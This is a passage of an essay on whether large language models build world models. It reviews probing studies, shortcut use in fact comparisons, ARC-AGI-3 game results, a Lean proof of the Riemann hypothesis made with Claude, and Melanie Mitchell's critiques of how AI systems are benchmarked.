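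They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training data included large amounts of text about physics. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the experiment mainly tested whether the models would recognise that the law applied.

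A network trained on legal Othello moves can keep enough information about the board to choose a legal move but lose some of the rest. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the right moves. Still, a network that had first learned to predict Othello moves could then learn to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same kind of network starting from scratch.

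In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the planetary result to choices in the training in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. This format did not indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places, and the network had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, small errors built up from one prediction to the next, so they added random noise to the training inputs, which taught the network to correct for errors.

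These two changes gave good predictions but not Newton's law. For that, they had to limit the network to the last two positions. Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newtonian motion follows approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

The network already has both positions, so it still needs to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force. With this restriction, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When the network received 100 positions, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, so that network had in effect learned Kepler's method.

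This shows that the earlier failure was not inevitable for this type of network. It doesn't fully answer the 2025 study, because the new simulations were simpler, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. Linear probes also can't show that the network could use the force in a new task. The network that used Kepler's method, which fits the curve, made the more accurate predictions. This counts against Sutskever's argument that better prediction leads a network towards the process behind the data.

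### Knowing a fact and not using it

An LLM can also answer by a shortcut even when it has the knowledge it needs. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (October 2025), Lehmann, Lee and colleagues asked ten models which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. They did the same for the populations of cities, the heights of buildings and seven other kinds of fact.

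Comparing the numbers the models gave for each item produced the right answer more often than asking the models to compare the items directly. Three surface cues influenced the direct comparisons: the order of the two names, how well known each was, and how closely each was associated with words such as "longest". Order had the largest effect. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on the three cues predicted their choices better than the numbers they gave.

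As with the syllogisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe, a wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a model has no representation of the relevant part of the world. The failures on the seating puzzles and the altered sums show only that a model did not reliably use a world model for the task, though that matters to anyone relying on its answers.

Larger models were better at choosing when to use their own numbers. Those with 32 billion parameters relied on their numbers more when the numbers were accurate or the two items were far apart. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed little sign of this, and some of them had more accurate numbers than much larger models but did worse on comparisons. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their answers still sometimes contradicted their own numbers. In many of the reasoning texts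 the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it.

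## Evidence from the strongest current systems

Mitchell wrote in 2023 that AI had not yet caught up with people's general abilities. The experiments described so far can't show whether that is still true, because they used small networks or models much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of those systems, so the evidence has to come from the systems' behavior.

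### Games without instructions

In 2023, Mitchell wrote that a humanlike model of Othello would, among other things, adapt flexibly to new variations of the game. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, requires more than this, because every game is new and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 110 of them private. On each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and either presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and a model learns little more from the prompt than that it is playing a game and should win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

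The scoring rewards players who work out the rules quickly. If a good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and a model needs a larger number, *a*, the model's score for that level is

score = (*h* / *a*)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Official runs stop at about five times the human number of actions, so any level a model finishes scores at least about 4%. A total below 1% therefore means that the model failed almost every level, not that it was slow. The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

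In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%. Two immediate successors, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a review of 160 replays and reasoning records by ARC Prize staff, found that the most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target pattern. In another, it finished the first level in 37 actions even though it wrongly interpreted a click as teleporting its character. It kept to that theory on the second level, which required pushing and matching shapes, and got stuck. Both models also misidentified new games as old ones, such as Tetris and Breakout.

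Part of the problem was memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. On the official leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of the paint game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

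Then scores rose quickly. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the latest come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The adapted setup uses features of the developer's system to preserve a model's reasoning between turns.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
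| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The adapted setup doesn't give a model hints about the games, and people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The right-hand column therefore seems the fairer answer to Mitchell's question, while the standard column is better for comparing companies.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it did this by turning each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and using them to track the game and plan its moves. Rules that predict the result of any available action amount to a simulator for one very small world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, accepted this on the day the results came out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus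 (2026) called it extraordinarily vindicating, since he had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and that he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks.

Practice on similar games may have given Astra another shortcut. The foundation has reason to worry about models that have practised on its tests. When Gemini 3 solved puzzles from the earlier ARC series, its reasoning matched number codes to the right colours although the prompt never mentioned colours, presumably because it had been trained on many such puzzles. But the private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately use many rules that the public ones lack, so a player who knows the format still has to work out those rules.

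The result differs from Sutskever's 2023 claim that training builds a model of the world into the network, because Astra wrote its models down while it played. The games are good evidence that it can construct a world model when it needs one, but weaker evidence about what its network had already learned. They are also small, orderly worlds where nothing moves until the player does.

### A new proof

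In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. This is a harder case for anyone who thinks that LLMs only retrieve. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the same abilities in this proof as in its games, including planning, memory and exploration.

Claude could not have recalled the proof, because no text contained one. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" does allow for new combinations of old material, and he expected LLMs to be useful for making guesses that something else checks. That partly describes what happened, because the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But the checker only accepts or rejects steps that someone or something else has to find, and "retrieval" is a poor name for finding a proof that mathematicians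 had failed to find for 167 years.

The proof is much weaker evidence about whether Claude has a model of the physical or social world. A proof depends only on definitions, axioms and rules of inference, all of which mathematicians can write down completely as text. Making sense of Mitchell's billboard takes knowledge of what people do and why, which isn't needed to prove a theorem about prime numbers. Mathematics also gives exact feedback, which much of everyday life does not. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field when their training covers it well and it has an exact test of correctness.

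### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's October 2025 blog post, *Do AI Reasoning Models Abstract and Reason Like Humans?*, is based on a study by Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

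The researchers tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to state its rule as well as produce the grid. They judged by hand whether the rule used the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or failed to fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule worked on all the examples, but it relied on arbitrary number labels and gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

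The models received the puzzles either as tables of numbers or as images. These results are for medium reasoning effort with access to programming tools:

| Model | Correct grids from numbers | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids from images | Intended rule stated from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
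| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw images, got 73% of the grids right, and only about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. Accuracy alone therefore made o3 look slightly more capable than people when it worked from numbers, and understated how much all three models had understood from images.

The comparison with humans is rough. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers, and nobody has tested whether people would use the same tricks if they saw numbers. A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer, although a model's grid followed from its rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

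A smaller experiment in the same paper shows why the tricks matter. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 puzzles from the original ARC set, but replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". Its accuracy over two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. The puzzles were logically identical, so part of the original score depended on familiarity with the digits, although the model kept most of its accuracy.

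GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 have since overtaken all the models in that study. A follow-up from September 2026 tested somewhat newer ones. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, reasoned that someone who has grasped a rule should be able to use it in several ways. They asked models to:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five new examples follows it;
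- make up a new example;
- repair a faulty example;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

On 400 public ARC puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid 84% to 89% of the time. Two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, did so 63% and 73% of the time. Across all five models, the rate of success on all five further tasks was 21% to 58%, which was 25 to 52 percentage points below the rate for producing the right grid. On 50 new puzzles that the team wrote, the rate of success on all five further tasks was 1% to 8%.

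Some of that drop is expected, because a model that passed each task 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 0.85⁵ ≈ 44% of the time. Every model passed all five more often than independence would predict from its separate scores. Retests of GPT-5.4 give better evidence of fragility. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which it had passed every task and gave it ten new sets of questions about each. It failed at least one set on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

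They also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got another question about the same puzzle wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. The figure is low partly because a wrong answer will usually conflict with a correct program. But it does rule out the explanation that the model was faithfully applying a mistaken rule. As with the rivers in the previous section, the model didn't use knowledge it had shown in another form.

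The follow-up has two important gaps. The team checked that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle, but did not measure how people do on all five tasks. It also ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort, and they came from the generation that scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. It didn't test GPT-6 Astra, so its results can't be used to answer Marcus's question about how robust the newer ability is.

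### Not like ours

In a March 2026 interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), Mitchell said that dealing with novelty takes something like a collection of world models, and that she didn't think LLMs had that capacity yet. The first ARC-AGI-3 scores, published the same month, supported her view. The September scores are strong evidence that the best systems now have that capacity, at least in small games.

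In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), her fullest recent statement, Mitchell argues that whatever world models LLMs may have, "those internal models are not like ours". Her evidence is that the systems fail in unexpected ways, such as answering a question correctly but getting it wrong when it is reworded in a way a person would find equivalent. She also quotes Sutskever's 2025 remark that models generalise far worse than people, which carries weight because he is an advocate of world models.

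She also argues that benchmarks are misleading. Test questions may have appeared in the training data, and a single accuracy figure does not show whether a system can handle small variations in the questions or gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Exams written for people, such as the bar exam, are designed for candidates who haven't memorised a large part of the internet.

One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem that asks how many kiwis Oliver has after picking 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. It adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a system that subtracts the five small ones gets 185. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this. The essay reports no results for the models of 2026,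 so the example can't show that the weakness persists. A correct answer from a current model wouldn't prove much either, because the problem is now in print and may be in the model's training data. A fair test would need new problems of the same kind.

The essay's account of why LLMs differ from people also became outdated quickly. Mitchell contrasts people, who actively seek information, with LLMs, which passively predict tokens. Passive prediction describes the main stage of training well, but it doesn't describe a system that explores an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need.

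In an August 2026 interview, introduced in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell calls AI a kind of "alien intelligence". She suggests improving how we test it by adapting the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, who also can't explain what they know. The interview recalls Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out correct answers with his hoof. He failed when a psychologist tried questions to which the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been reading people's posture. Swapping digits for symbols is the same kind of control, since it removes a cue that the solver shouldn't need.

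The best reply to Mitchell is that a world model needn't be humanlike to be real or useful. Her 2025 definition doesn't require a world model to resemble people's. Astra's private shorthand probably looks nothing like a human player's thoughts, yet Astra used it to track the games well enough to beat most of them. Beger and colleagues partly agree. They don't count unintended rules as incorrect, and they grant that non-humanlike reasoning can be desirable, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences that people would miss.

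This reply is a good answer to the complaint that a model's concepts are strange, but not to the complaint that they fail on new cases. Gemini's rule about colour numbers was poor because it gave the wrong answer on the next grid, and it would have been just as poor if a person had thought of it. By this standard, GPT-5.4's failures on new questions about puzzles it had already passed matter more than the unusual wording of o3's rules.

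Humanlike concepts matter in their own right when a system deals with people. A system that predicts how a patient will take bad news, or explains its decision to a judge, has to work with the distinctions those people make. Sutskever claimed in 2023 that networks learn about human hopes and motivations, but neither grid puzzles nor proofs test this.
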